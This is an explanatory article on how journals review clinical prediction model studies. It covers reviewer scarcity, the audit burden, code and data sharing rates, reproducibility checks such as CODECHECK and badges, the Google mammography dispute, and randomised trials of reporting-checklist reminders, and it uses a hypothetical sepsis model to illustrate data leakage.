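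In *Reviewer Engagement Trends at a Journal*, Morley, Prunuske and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,951 review invitations from PRiMER, a journal of medical education research that they edit. Reviewers accepted 56% of invitations in 2020, 36% in 2024 and 39% in the first seven months of 2025. The share of accepting reviewers who delivered a review fell from 89% in 2021 to 76% in 2025. At the 2025 rates, the journal needs about 3.4 invitations for each finished review (1 ÷ (0.386 × 0.762)). *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* cites an analysis of 19 journals in which about 37% of invited reviewers accepted. Silverchair's 22% may therefore be too low for some medical journals, although PRiMER's acceptance rate has also fallen steeply.

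Submissions are also rising. An eye-research journal received 1,831 manuscripts in 2021 and 2,312 in 2024, an increase of 26%, according to *Behind the Scenes at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science*. Its average time to a first decision rose only from 38 to 41 days. Editors elsewhere have coped partly by rejecting more papers without review. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that such rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while decisions on submissions grew by 43%.

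In *When peer review drags on*, Felisi, Vecchio and Odone (2026) cite an estimate that 20% of biomedical researchers do up to 90% of the reviews. An editor looking for someone to audit a model would probably approach those same researchers.

### Formulaic papers from public datasets

Some of the new submissions take very little work to write. Anyone can download data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large US survey. An author can pick one factor and one disease, test whether they are associated, and then change either one to produce another paper. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Spick, 2025) found 341 such papers over ten years. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October, a pace of about 245 a year.

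A popular dataset can attract honest researchers too, so the number of papers alone doesn't show that they are bad. Spick also found that authors used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, and did not account for the risk of false discoveries. If researchers test 100 factors unrelated to a disease, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and each could become a paper. A follow-up study compared the number of papers using 36 health datasets with a forecast based on trends before 2023. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) summarizes that study and describes the surge as possibly systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

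Most of these papers look for associations rather than build prediction models, but like the sepsis paper, they need reviewers who understand health data. The publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a single year for relying on simple queries of public data, and over 3,000 of them used NHANES. *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026) reports these figures from a MedPage Today article. If Frontiers had sent all 12,000 to two reviewers for four hours each, the reviewers would have spent 96,000 hours, enough for about a thousand audits like the one in the sepsis budget.

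Frontiers now requires authors who analyse only public data to add a new experiment or further data from their own institution. An editor can apply this rule without a reviewer, which saves time. But the rule could also keep out useful work, such as a paper by an independent team that tested the sepsis model using only public data from MIMIC and found that it failed.

### Which papers deserve an audit?

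A journal that publishes 200 prediction studies a year would need 19,000 hours, or about ten full-time auditors, to audit them all at 95 hours each. If hospitals go on to use five of the models, more than 18,000 of those hours will have been spent on audits that don't directly protect a patient. Even five may be too high an estimate, since a review of 606 COVID-19 models found only seven potentially useful.

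The case for auditing every paper is that a flawed one can do harm even if nobody uses its model. Eighty-six review articles cited models built on the doubtful stroke and diabetes tables, and more than a dozen studies reused the faulty cancer microbiome data. Other papers had cited the original Duke study 212 times by August 2009. This is a good reason to check every paper in some way, but not to spend 95 hours on each. An editor could have caught the problem with the stroke table just by asking where the patients came from.

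Ordinary reading could also reduce the number of audits. Coombes estimated that about two-thirds of papers that used gene-activity and similar data to make predictions gave too little detail for anyone to verify them. Of the rest, about half contained a common statistical error that a reader could find in the methods section. An editor could return both groups to their authors, leaving about one paper in six for a possible audit. These estimates come from small samples of papers published in 2004 and 2007, so the proportions may have changed.

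Choosing the remaining papers by clinical consequence is sensible. Baggerly and Coombes did the same, and Baggerly told the Institute of Medicine that they had to because the checks take so much time. But editors can't easily predict which models will reach patients. The first Duke trial began within about six months of the paper, and Baggerly and Coombes didn't learn about the trials until June 2009. Authors' claims are a poor guide, since two-thirds of the papers based on the stroke table made practical recommendations.

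Better signals would be a registered trial, an online calculator, an application to a regulator or a hospital's decision to install the model. Most of these come after publication, so journals can't do all the auditing. Baggerly wanted models to be auditable before any trial begins, and he asked funding agencies to set aside money for audits.

A journal with one full-time auditor could check about 20 of its 200 papers a year. Choosing a few of these at random would be worthwhile, because if the auditor looked only at the most consequential papers, the journal would learn little about how often the others are wrong, and their authors would know that nobody would check them.

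### Would paying reviewers help?

Of the reviewers LeBlanc and colleagues surveyed, 87.5% had never been compensated, and the others mostly received discounts or access to journals. The researchers estimated that a first review costs US$179 in the reviewer's time. At the survey's typical wage of about $46 an hour, the sepsis audit would cost nearly $4,400 before overheads.

The evidence on paying for ordinary reviews is mixed. Felisi and colleagues write that some pilot schemes have persuaded more reviewers to accept. They also write, citing a 2025 trial in *Critical Care Medicine*, that payment is expensive and speeds up reviews only slightly. The Discovery Stack pilot found that a few late reviewers caused most of its delays, and it suggests modest payments for reviews that arrive on time. None of this shows whether paid reviewers find more errors.

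Paid reviewers may spend longer on a paper. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public. Reinstein (2025) reports in *Inside The Unjournal* that the evaluators it surveyed spent a median of eight hours on each evaluation, twice the figure in LeBlanc's survey, and that the longest took 32 hours. But The Unjournal deals mainly with economics and social science and asks for detailed reports, so payment may not explain the difference.

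Unlike giving a reviewer a small reward, paying for an audit would mean hiring someone for two or three weeks, and the journal could specify which checks to do. If it audited 20 papers out of 200 and spread the cost over all of them, each paper's share would be about $440. Felisi and colleagues worry that journals would pass such costs on through publication fees, which early-career researchers can least afford. Paying for audits also won't quickly increase the number of people who understand both hospital records and code, and statistical reviewers are already scarce.

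If a model is about to enter use, the hospital or company that wants it could pay for the check instead. A $4,400 fee spread over 40,000 admissions comes to 11 cents per patient stay. A company shouldn't choose the auditor of its own model, but it could pay the fee and let the journal or the hospital choose.

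## What changes when authors share code and data?

The sepsis audit would take fewer than 95 hours if the team shared its files with the manuscript. The auditor could run the team's software unchanged and use the selection code to see which admissions the team had used. But authors seldom share everything, and the errors she could find would depend on which files she got.

### What each file lets a reviewer check

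| Shared item | What a reviewer can do with it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read the order of the steps and the exact database query | Faults in the records |
| Sample or synthetic records | Run the code without the full dataset | Whether the published numbers are right |
| Raw data | Count duplicates, compare timestamps, look at labels | Whether the patients exist |
| Trained weights | Test the finished model on new patients | How the team trained it |
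| Fixed software environment | Run the code with the authors' software versions | Any error in the method |
| Predictions and outcomes for the test patients | Recompute the AUC and check calibration | Whether the test patients were new to the model |

Code is most useful for finding errors in the order and timing of steps. A reviewer could check in the sepsis team's program whether the search for each patient's highest lactate stopped after the first day. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet give other examples in *Position* (2026) of mistakes that readers can't see in a paper, such as letting a model learn from the test data. They also warn that authors may leave steps out of the code they release, including score-raising tricks that the paper barely mentions.

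Reviewers who run the code on synthetic records can find out whether it crashes or does something the paper doesn't describe, but they may not detect leakage. If every admission in the sepsis team's synthetic data belonged to a different patient, splitting the data by admission would not put the same patient in both the training and test sets. The score would be inflated only on the real records, where some patients were admitted more than once.

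With the trained weights, another hospital can validate the model externally, which could expose a shortcut such as the chest drains. But it can learn very little from the weights alone about how the team trained the model or on what data.

A fixed software environment is often a container, which packages the code with the exact versions of the programs it needs. If a paper reports an AUC of 0.88 and an auditor gets 0.84 in the team's own container, she can rule out a software update as the cause of the difference, but the container won't show her whether there is an error in the modelling.

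The file of predictions is the easiest item for authors to share. The sepsis team could send the journal a table with one row for each of the 10,000 test admissions, giving the predicted risk and whether sepsis developed. From these two columns, a reviewer could recompute the AUC and draw the calibration plot that the statistician asked for.

### A wrong result can reproduce perfectly

Computational reproducibility means getting the published numbers again from the authors' own data and code. A study with data leakage can pass this test.

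Suppose a team has two scans from each of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease, but the scans contain no sign of the disease. The team's model has only learned to recognise patients. The team puts a random 20% of the 2,000 scans in the test set. About 320 of these 400 scans belong to a patient whose other scan was in the training set, so the model repeats the diagnosis it learned for that patient and is right every time. It guesses on the other 80 and gets about 40 right, so its accuracy is about 360 out of 400, or 90%.

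The team then shares its code, its scans and a container. A reviewer who runs everything gets exactly the published accuracy, because the code fixes the random seed, the number that determines which scans the program picks. If she changes the seed, the program picks different scans and the accuracy is still about 90%. Another team that wrote its own program from the paper's description would also get about 90% if it split the data by scan. The accuracy falls to 50% only when someone splits the data by patient or tests the model on new patients.

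Sharing code and data makes errors in splitting the data much easier to find, since the reviewer can find the line that does the split, change it and rerun the code. Rerunning the code unchanged catches other problems, such as a number copied wrongly into the abstract, a figure left over from an earlier version, or fabricated results.

A result can also be reproducible but have little value. In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca cite an analysis of 18 algorithms from leading conferences. Only seven were reproducible, and simple rules of thumb could outperform six of those seven.

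### How many authors share their code?

The most detailed figures on clinical prediction models come from Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*. They collected the open-access papers that had cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI by August 2025, and kept the 3,967 that built, tested or updated a prediction model. They used GPT-5.2, a language model, to extract any links to code. Two researchers checked it against 500 papers they had labelled by hand, and found it 92.3% accurate at retrieving links.

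Only 482 of the papers (12.2%) shared code. For most of these, the researchers downloaded the repository and found at least one code file. They relied on the authors' statements for 75 papers with code in an appendix and 27 with code on a website that the researchers' software couldn't read.

Code sharing has risen slowly, from 4.5% of papers in 2016 to 14.5% in 2024 and 15.8% in the part of 2025 that the review covered. In 2025, 29.7% of the papers citing TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing the original TRIPOD. The latter figure is close to the 11.4% average for TRIPOD papers over the whole period, so much of the recent rise seems to come from authors who use the newer guideline. TRIPOD+AI, unlike the original checklist, has an item on code, which may have prompted some of them to share it. But authors who choose a guideline written with machine learning in mind may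 also be more used to publishing code.

Differences between journals were larger. Of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the review, 17 had no papers that shared code. The highest rates were at Nature Communications (10 of 14 papers), npj Digital Medicine (16 of 28), and PLOS Digital Health and PLOS Medicine (10 of 19 each). All four give authors guidance on sharing code, but they may also attract authors with more training in computing. The exact order means little with so few papers per journal.

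The overall rate for prediction models could well be lower than 12.2%, because the review covered only authors who had cited a reporting guideline.

In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) examined 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in health and 2,082 from PubMed, all from 2018 to 2024. They report that 74% relied on private data or did not share code. Fewer than a fifth of the PubMed papers linked to code, and about a quarter used public data, compared with 60% to 70% of the conference papers. Studies of electronic health records, such as the sepsis paper, shared code least often.

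The 74% is probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues identified public data by searching for the names of well-known datasets. When they read 30 papers, they found that half used public data, compared with the third they had estimated from the search. Their estimate for code matched the manual count.

Medical journals have changed less than conferences have. A review of 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019, cited by Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues, found that 55% of the healthcare papers used public data and 21% shared code. According to Wu and colleagues, code sharing has since increased at the health conferences, though at least 58% of recent papers at one of them, MLHC, still don't share code. The rate in PubMed has barely changed. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five of the large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences they studied.

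### Does the shared code run?

A reviewer who downloads the code may not get it to work. Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tried to rerun notebooks (documents that combine code, results and comments) from biomedical papers. Of the 22,578 written in Python, 1,203 (5.3%) ran from beginning to end without an error.

The researchers used an automatic process that stopped whenever a notebook didn't list the software it needed or that software would no longer install, so the result doesn't mean that 95% of the notebooks were faulty. The process ran 10,388 notebooks, and about 12% of those finished. A person could have got some of the rest to run by correcting a file path or downloading a dataset. But a reviewer with four hours for the whole paper might not spend long on such repairs.

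Sounack and colleagues looked for features that make code easier to rerun in the 380 repositories they could open:

| Feature | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| A README file, which introduces the code | 80.5% |
| A README that explains the code's purpose and outputs | 52.1% |
| A list of the software needed | 37.6% |
| A list that also specifies versions | 21.6% |
| The data, or a sample of them | 37.1% |
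| Hardware requirements | 8.4% |
| Tests | 3.9% |

Software versions matter because a package's default settings can change, and the same code may then give a different answer. About 82 repositories specified versions, equivalent to 2% of the 3,967 papers in the review. Of the 286 repositories whose analysis involved randomness, 64.3% fixed the seed.

Tests are short programs that check whether the main program does what its author intended. The sepsis team could write one, about three lines long, that stops the analysis if any patient appears in both the training set and the test set. Before anyone wrote the paper, it would catch the mistake of splitting by admission. Only about 15 of the 380 repositories contained any tests.

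Journals with high rates of code sharing did not necessarily have better repositories. Requiring authors to post their code doesn't ensure that anyone else can use it. The team behind the review is preparing TRIPOD-Code, a checklist for what a repository should contain.

### What do journals require?

In *Questionable practices in data and code sharing policy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) read the policies of 931 highly ranked medical journals and found that only 85 (9.1%) required authors both to share data or code and to state where readers could find it. Sixty of those 85 journals described no way to check that the shared files were genuine.

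Three journals that publish prediction models illustrate the range of current rules.

| Journal | Rule on code | Who sees it, and when | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BMJ | Required with all research since May 2024 | Readers, alongside the published paper | Open data for 19 of 33 trials in 2025; no count for code |
| PLOS Medicine | Required for papers submitted since 22 April 2026 | Reviewers, then the public at publication | 10 of 19 prediction papers shared code under the earlier, softer policy |
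| npj Digital Medicine | Statement required; editors may decline a paper if important code is unavailable | Reviewers can ask for it | 16 of 28 prediction papers shared code |

The BMJ's rule on data is narrower than its rule on code. Loder, Macdonald and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ*, announced that researchers running trials must put their data in a public repository before publication. They left out other research for now because of problems such as privacy and permissions. The sepsis team would therefore have to publish its code but not its records.

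A rule requiring authors to share code might have deterred the Surgisphere papers or stopped their publication, as Loder and colleagues suggest, but someone able to invent data on 96,032 patients could also write code to analyse it. A requirement to share the patient records would have been much harder to meet, and The BMJ doesn't yet have one for observational studies.

PLOS Medicine now requires authors to share their code, which it previously only expected. In *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research* (2026), Lumbard, Cadwallader and Soper justify the change by arguing that code is as essential as the data it analyses. Authors who can't release their data must still release the code, with synthetic data if possible, and the journal's staff consider any request for an exemption.

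The publisher's general policy, *Our Code Policy*, also applies at npj Digital Medicine. It asks for a repository that assigns a permanent identifier and says a link to GitHub, a website for sharing code, is not enough. Authors can change or delete code on GitHub, so a reader may not find the version used for the paper. Yet 83.4% of the repositories in Sounack and colleagues' review were on GitHub.

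Compulsory rules seem to work better than encouragement. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* (Sharma, 2024) examined 453 papers from eight journals that publish a lot of computational biology. The odds that a paper shared its code were 2.3 times higher at journals with a compulsory policy. At Bioinformatics, where sharing was compulsory, 88.3% of papers had code, compared with 18.6% at Nucleic Acids Research, which only encouraged it. Bioinformatics authors probably find it easier to publish code anyway, because many of them write software for a living.

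Trials in The BMJ give stronger evidence because they come from one journal before and after it changed its data-sharing rule. *Availability of individual patient data* reports that none of 32 trials published there in 2023 had open patient data, but 19 of 33 did in 2025, after the new rule. At five other major journals with weaker rules, the rate in 2025 was between 0% and 5.6%. However, seven BMJ papers linked to a repository where the researchers could not get any data.

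A sharing statement is of little use if nobody checks it. Li and colleagues read 3,191 papers that The BMJ, JAMA, The New England Journal of Medicine and The Lancet had published by the end of 2022, when all four required such a statement. A third of the papers had none. In another 431, the authors promised public data or code, but the researchers couldn't access the files for 168 of these. By following the authors' statements, they could reproduce the results of only 16 papers, or 0.5% of the total. Most authors had not offered public files, but even if all 16 papers were among the 431 whose authors had, the rate would be under 4%.

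### Do reviewers open the files?

No journal in the table requires reviewers to look at code. PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance* encourages reviewers to look at it but doesn't require them to include it in their review, and it makes authors responsible for the code's quality. Large machine-learning conferences have similar rules. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that reviewers there browse code for details missing from the paper but don't fully evaluate it.

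In *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, the editors Celi, Citi and colleagues (2019) report that they required code for submission and checked that it was available for every paper. They passed the code to reviewers where possible, but they didn't expect anyone to review it and didn't try to run it themselves. They write that reviewers would ideally examine code as rigorously as the paper, but that this would be a lot to ask of people who were already overstretched. They hoped readers would check the code after publication.

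Broken links also suggest that few people look at the shared code. Sounack and colleagues found 447 links to repositories in published papers, and 38 of them were broken, usually because the repository was private, the address contained a mistake or the link went to a user's profile. Some of the private repositories may have been open during review, but a mistyped address was presumably already wrong then, and anyone who clicked on it would have noticed.

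Opening the files can be worthwhile even for a reviewer who has no time to run them. Reading all 4,000 lines of the sepsis team's code would take 20 hours, but searching it for the word "split" takes seconds. The reviewer could then check whether the team selected its variables before splitting the data, and whether it split by patient or by admission. These checks would take perhaps half an hour and cover two of the most common kinds of leakage.

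### Why authors keep their files

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing data. Hospital records contain facts that patients told only their doctors, and removing the names may not be enough, because someone could recognise a patient from a rare disease and an admission date. In the European Union, an organisation can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue for a serious breach of data protection law. A hospital's lawyers therefore have good reason to refuse to share a dataset if they aren't sure it is anonymous.

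Patients' own wishes are less clear. Celi and colleagues cite a survey of people in clinical trials, 93% of whom would let scientists use their data. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that over 89% of patients oppose sharing their data for secondary use. The survey of trial participants is weak evidence about the sepsis patients, because people who volunteer for a trial have already agreed to take part in research, while the sepsis patients came to hospital only because they were ill.

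Controlled access addresses much of the privacy objection. Researchers who want to use the MIMIC intensive-care records take a course on research ethics and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. A reviewer could do the same, but one who didn't already have access probably couldn't get it within a two-week deadline.

Another solution is to send the code to the data. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records in England, lets researchers write programs using dummy data. It runs the programs on the real records and returns only summary results. A journal could ask a hospital to run a reviewer's checks in the same way. The reviewer would send a short program that counts the patients who appear in both sets, and get back a single number. Some editors in *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review* were willing to have an independent intermediary look at confidential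 data, but would leave the final decision to the authors.

Some technical solutions to the privacy problem are less useful to reviewers. In federated learning, several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, sending only the model's updated parameters to a central server. This protects patients, but an auditor who sees only the parameters can't count duplicate records or read the notes on which a label was based.

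None of these arguments justifies withholding code, which rarely contains anything about patients. Celi and colleagues mention an exception, a word embedding (a table of numbers that represents the meanings of words) built from detailed patient notes. In an example from PLOS, researchers who studied British general-practice records published their code, while the records stayed under licence and other researchers could apply for them.

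Authors also cite the effort of sharing, and worry that their code is untidy, that someone will find bugs in it, or that strangers will email them for help. Celi and colleagues grant that each worry has some truth to it but think authors should share anyway. Hicsonmez and colleagues are less sympathetic, and argue that if the software is a mess, the results may be too. Finding bugs is also one of the purposes of sharing code. Sharing may take less effort than authors expect, since several teams that had offered PLOS ONE data "upon request" provided links to public repositories once the editors asked.

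Commercial ownership is a harder problem, because a company may lose money if competitors can copy its model. Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, in *Predictive analytics in health care*, call it unethical to hide an algorithm for profit, because outsiders then can't tell whether it works as advertised. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that secrecy gains a company little. If its paper is detailed enough for others to rebuild the model, secrecy only delays competitors, and if it isn't, the paper has little scientific value. They cite a researcher who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. A good description can therefore sometimes replace code, but it can't replace the private scans used to train a medical model.

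### The mammography dispute

In January 2020, Nature published a study by a team at Google and several partners, who had trained a model to find breast cancer in mammograms. On scans from Britain and the United States, the model produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than the doctors who had originally read them. The authors did not release their code because, they said, it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools, infrastructure and hardware.

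That October, Nature published a critique by Haibe-Kains and colleagues, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. The signatories included Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who co-wrote the textbook with the random-gene example. They argued that the original paper left out details needed to retrain the model, including some of its settings. They didn't accept reliance on internal tools as a reason to withhold the code, because containers and similar software exist to deal with that problem. Without the code, they wrote, other scientists couldn't check the results or build on them.

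The Google team replied in the same issue. It added a longer description of its methods and noted that researchers could apply for access to the British scans, though not the American ones. The team said it was keeping the trained model private because a hospital might use it on patients without a regulator's approval, it was unclear who would then be liable, and someone might be able to extract information about the training patients from the weights. It also argued that medical technology has to be commercially sustainable.

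The critics were right that readers could not verify the study. A longer description would help another team build a similar model, but if that model scored differently, the difference wouldn't show whether the original score was wrong. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still used the study as an example of irreproducible work.

The Google team's reasons are also real, but they concern releasing the model to everyone. A reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement could have examined the code on Google's own computers without putting any patient at risk. An independent hospital could have run the model on mammograms that Google had never seen and reported the results. A list of the model's scores and the true diagnoses would have let readers recalculate its accuracy without revealing anything about how the model worked.

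BMJ's *Data sharing* policy lets the publisher request confidential access to any primary data needed to verify an article's results, even though most BMJ journals don't require authors to share data publicly.

### Who could run the code instead?

If reviewers are too busy to run code, a journal can assign someone else to do it. The statistics journal Biostatistics appointed an editor for reproducibility in 2009. Authors could volunteer their code and data, and the editor marked the paper with an R if he reproduced its results.

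The American Journal of Political Science went further and required a check. After the editors accepted a paper, staff at a university data archive reran its analysis, and the journal published the paper only once the numbers matched. Those involved reported in 2017 that this took about eight hours per paper. At that rate, a medical journal with 200 prediction studies a year would need 1,600 hours, or less than one full-time employee, compared with ten for full audits. Medical papers would probably take longer, because political scientists can more often send their data to the journal.

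CODECHECK offers a similar service to any journal or author. A volunteer follows the authors' instructions, runs the code, compares the output with the figures and tables in the paper, and publishes a certificate describing what happened. The volunteer doesn't judge whether the method was sound, so the 90% accuracy from the duplicate scans would still get a certificate.

Several computing publishers award badges to papers. IEEE Access gives one for accessible code and another when the journal's own team confirms that the code runs and produces the results the authors describe. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes between results that others reproduced with the authors' files and results they replicated without them. López-Moreno and colleagues report that some ACM badges are associated with better long-term availability of the files, but that having files evaluated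 doesn't generally make an article more visible, so authors whose only reward is more attention may not submit them.

Hicsonmez and colleagues want a check that takes less work, in which authors submit their training logs, the model's predictions and the program that calculates the scores. One reviewer would run that program and compare the result with the paper. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short program and between 45 minutes and an hour for a long one. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the predictions, and that neither check rules out leakage. For the sepsis paper, the check would confirm that the 0.88 came from a real list of predictions, but not that those predictions were fair.

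Checks can also happen after publication, when there is no deadline. López-Moreno and colleagues propose that independent researchers who try to verify a published paper send the journal a report. The journal would send each report for peer review and add a badge to the original article if the attempt succeeded. They want journals to run the system because outside platforms can disappear. Papers with Code, a popular website that linked papers to their code, disappeared in 2025, and some of its records are not fully recoverable.

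Badges can mislead readers in medicine, where much of the data is private. If a paper has no badge, someone may have tried to verify it and failed, or nobody may have been able to try. Journals could avoid this by also publishing failed attempts and the reason for each failure.

Rerunning the authors' code would have caught few of the failures described earlier. Surgisphere would have failed this check immediately, but the cancer microbiome group's code ran without trouble and produced accurate models even from empty data. Anyone who gets a paper's code to run should therefore also run it with a few changes. Once the sepsis program works, it takes only minutes of the checker's time to shuffle the outcomes, split the data by patient or remove the antibiotic orders, and see how the 0.88 changes.

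## Do reporting checklists lead to better reviews?

Reviewers who don't open the code depend on what the authors chose to write. If the sepsis paper doesn't state how many patients its 40,000 admissions came from, a reviewer has to notice that the number is missing. A checklist should make such gaps easier to spot, and many journals already require authors to submit one.

### What the checklists cover

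A bad study can meet every item in a reporting guideline if its authors describe it fully. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions for judging whether a study's design or analysis distorts its results. A few broader lists cover both reporting and methods.

| Instrument | Type | What it covers | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guideline | Studies that build or test a prediction model | April 2024 |
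| CONSORT-AI | Reporting guideline | Randomised trials of treatments or tools that include AI | 2020 |
| CLAIM | Reporting guideline | AI studies in medical imaging | 2024 |
| STARD-AI | Reporting guideline | Studies of how accurately an AI test makes a diagnosis | September 2025 |
| TRIPOD-Code | Reporting guideline | Code from prediction studies | In preparation |
| PROBAST+AI | Risk-of-bias tool | Prediction models of any kind | March 2025 |
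| REFORMS | Broader list | Machine learning in any science | 2024 |
| APPRAISE-AI | Broader list, with a score out of 100 | AI studies meant to support clinical decisions | 2023 |

TRIPOD+AI is the guideline that fits the sepsis paper. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, some with several parts, for a total of 52 parts. The guideline applies to both regression and machine learning and replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Collins and colleagues write that it "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to PROBAST to appraise quality.

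*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates PROBAST with 16 questions about how a team built its model and 18 about how it measured the model's performance. The two sets are separate because a team can correctly measure a low AUC for a carelessly built model, while leakage can make any model's AUC too high.

The newest guideline in the table is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Its scope overlaps with the others. For example, a paper on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could fall under TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and STARD-AI.

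### Filling in the checklist for the sepsis paper

Suppose the sepsis team completes the TRIPOD+AI checklist before submitting. Item 21 requires the team to report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. The team had counted only admissions, so it now counts the patients too and reports that the 40,000 admissions came from 31,000 people. A reviewer can then see that some patients were admitted more than once, and can ask whether the team kept each patient's admissions together when it split the data.

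It did not, and the effect could be large. If 25,000 of the patients had one admission, 3,000 had two and 3,000 had three, a random split would leave about a third of the test admissions with another stay by the same patient in the training set. Reviewers can detect this fault if the manuscript includes one extra number.

Item 9b requires authors to define each predictor, including how and when they measured it, so the team reports that the model uses antibiotic orders from the first day. The physician on the panel knows why doctors on this ward prescribe those drugs and can therefore spot the leakage without help from the machine-learning researcher.

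Other items are easier to satisfy. Under item 12e, the team must list the measures it used to evaluate the model and explain why it chose them, but it could meet the item using only the AUC. Item 18f covers code availability, and "the code is not available" is a complete answer. A paper could meet all the open-science items with no protocol, no registration and no shared files, although the reviewers would at least know what to ask for.

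A completed checklist can also hide an error. A team may believe its lactate values come from the first day of a patient's stay when its query actually covers the whole stay. It can then tick every box and give the correct page numbers, and the AUC will still be too high.

Reviewers would catch more with PROBAST+AI than with TRIPOD+AI. One PROBAST+AI question is whether there was evidence that the team avoided data leakage when it split the data, so a paper that doesn't mention repeat patients would be rated poorly. Another is whether the predictors were assessed without knowledge of the outcome, which could expose the problem with the antibiotic orders. A third is whether each predictor would be available when doctors used the model. But reviewers would usually answer these questions from the manuscript, and for the lactate they would wrongly answer yes to the third.

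### Two trials of reminding reviewers

Two randomised trials, reported in 2023, tested whether published papers improve when a journal asks reviewers to check reporting items. The trials ran at seven journals, five from BMJ and two from PLOS. CONSORT-PR covered manuscripts reporting clinical trial results, and SPIRIT-PR covered clinical trial protocols submitted to BMJ Open. CONSORT and SPIRIT are the reporting guidelines for these two kinds of paper.

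For each guideline, the researchers chose ten important items that authors often report badly. They randomly assigned each manuscript to a reminder or to usual practice. In the reminder group, the journal emailed the reviewers asking them to check the ten items. Reviewers and authors didn't know the purpose of the study, and the people who scored the published papers didn't know which group each paper came from.

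| | CONSORT-PR | SPIRIT-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts randomised | 510 | 244 |
| Manuscripts published | 243 | 178 |
| Items adequately reported, with reminder | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Items adequately reported, usual practice | 66.6% | 45.6% |
| Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?* (Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues, 2025) explains that, when planning the trials, the researchers decided a reminder would be worthwhile if it led to at least one more adequately reported item out of ten, or 10 percentage points. Both confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data) end below that. The trials are therefore fairly strong evidence that a reminder alone doesn't improve reporting enough to be worthwhile.

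### Where the effect was lost

To find out why the reminders failed, Ramirez and colleagues read the first-round reviews of 533 of the 754 manuscripts. They had no access to the reviews at the PLOS journals.

Reviewers who were emailed a reminder asked for clarification of 21.1% of the ten items, or about two per manuscript, compared with 13.1% for reviewers who weren't. This difference of 8.0 percentage points shrank to 4.2 when the researchers left out requests on manuscripts that the journals didn't publish, and to 2.6 when they counted only requests about items that were adequately reported in the published paper. Authors adequately reported about 55% of the items that reviewers had asked about, whether or not the reviewers had received a reminder.

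Ramirez and colleagues blame both the rejected manuscripts and the requests that authors didn't meet. The rejections explain less than they appear to, because the researchers calculated the 4.2 figure by dropping requests on unpublished manuscripts while still dividing by the number of items in all the manuscripts. For published papers alone, reviewers queried 20.5% of items with a reminder (308 of 1,500) and 13.0% without (197 of 1,520), so the difference is still 7.6 points. Rejections also can't explain why the published papers were no better, because the trials scored only published papers.

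The authors' responses matter more. If we count only the items that authors then reported adequately, the 7.6 points fall to 4.6, or about half an item per paper. Both trials' confidence intervals include an effect that small. Journals could recover some of the loss by having an editor or staff member check each revision against the reviewers' requests, as Ramirez and colleagues recommend.

But the reviewers missed a lot, even with the ten items in front of them. In SPIRIT-PR, reviewers who got the reminder queried roughly two items per manuscript, yet the published protocols in that group still fell short on more than five. Across both trials, more than half of the manuscripts in the reminder group had no reviewer who mentioned a reporting guideline. Some reviewers had submitted their reports before the reminder email went out, but they made up only 7% of the group.

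### A trained checker at BMJ Open

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had a trained checker assess the reporting instead of the reviewers. They randomly assigned 24 clinical trial reports at BMJ Open to usual review or to usual review plus a check of eight important CONSORT items. The checker was a PhD student who had spent two years studying how to get authors to follow reporting guidelines.

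He used the authors' own checklist to find each item in the manuscript, then wrote a list of specific requests. If a paper described a trial only as "double-blind", for example, he asked the authors to state who didn't know which treatment each patient was getting, and quoted a good example from another paper. The editor sent this list to the authors with the reviewers' reports.

After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. Adjusted for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine checked manuscripts that went back to their authors reached the full score. In the control group, only one of nine had a full score after revision, and it already had a full score before revision.

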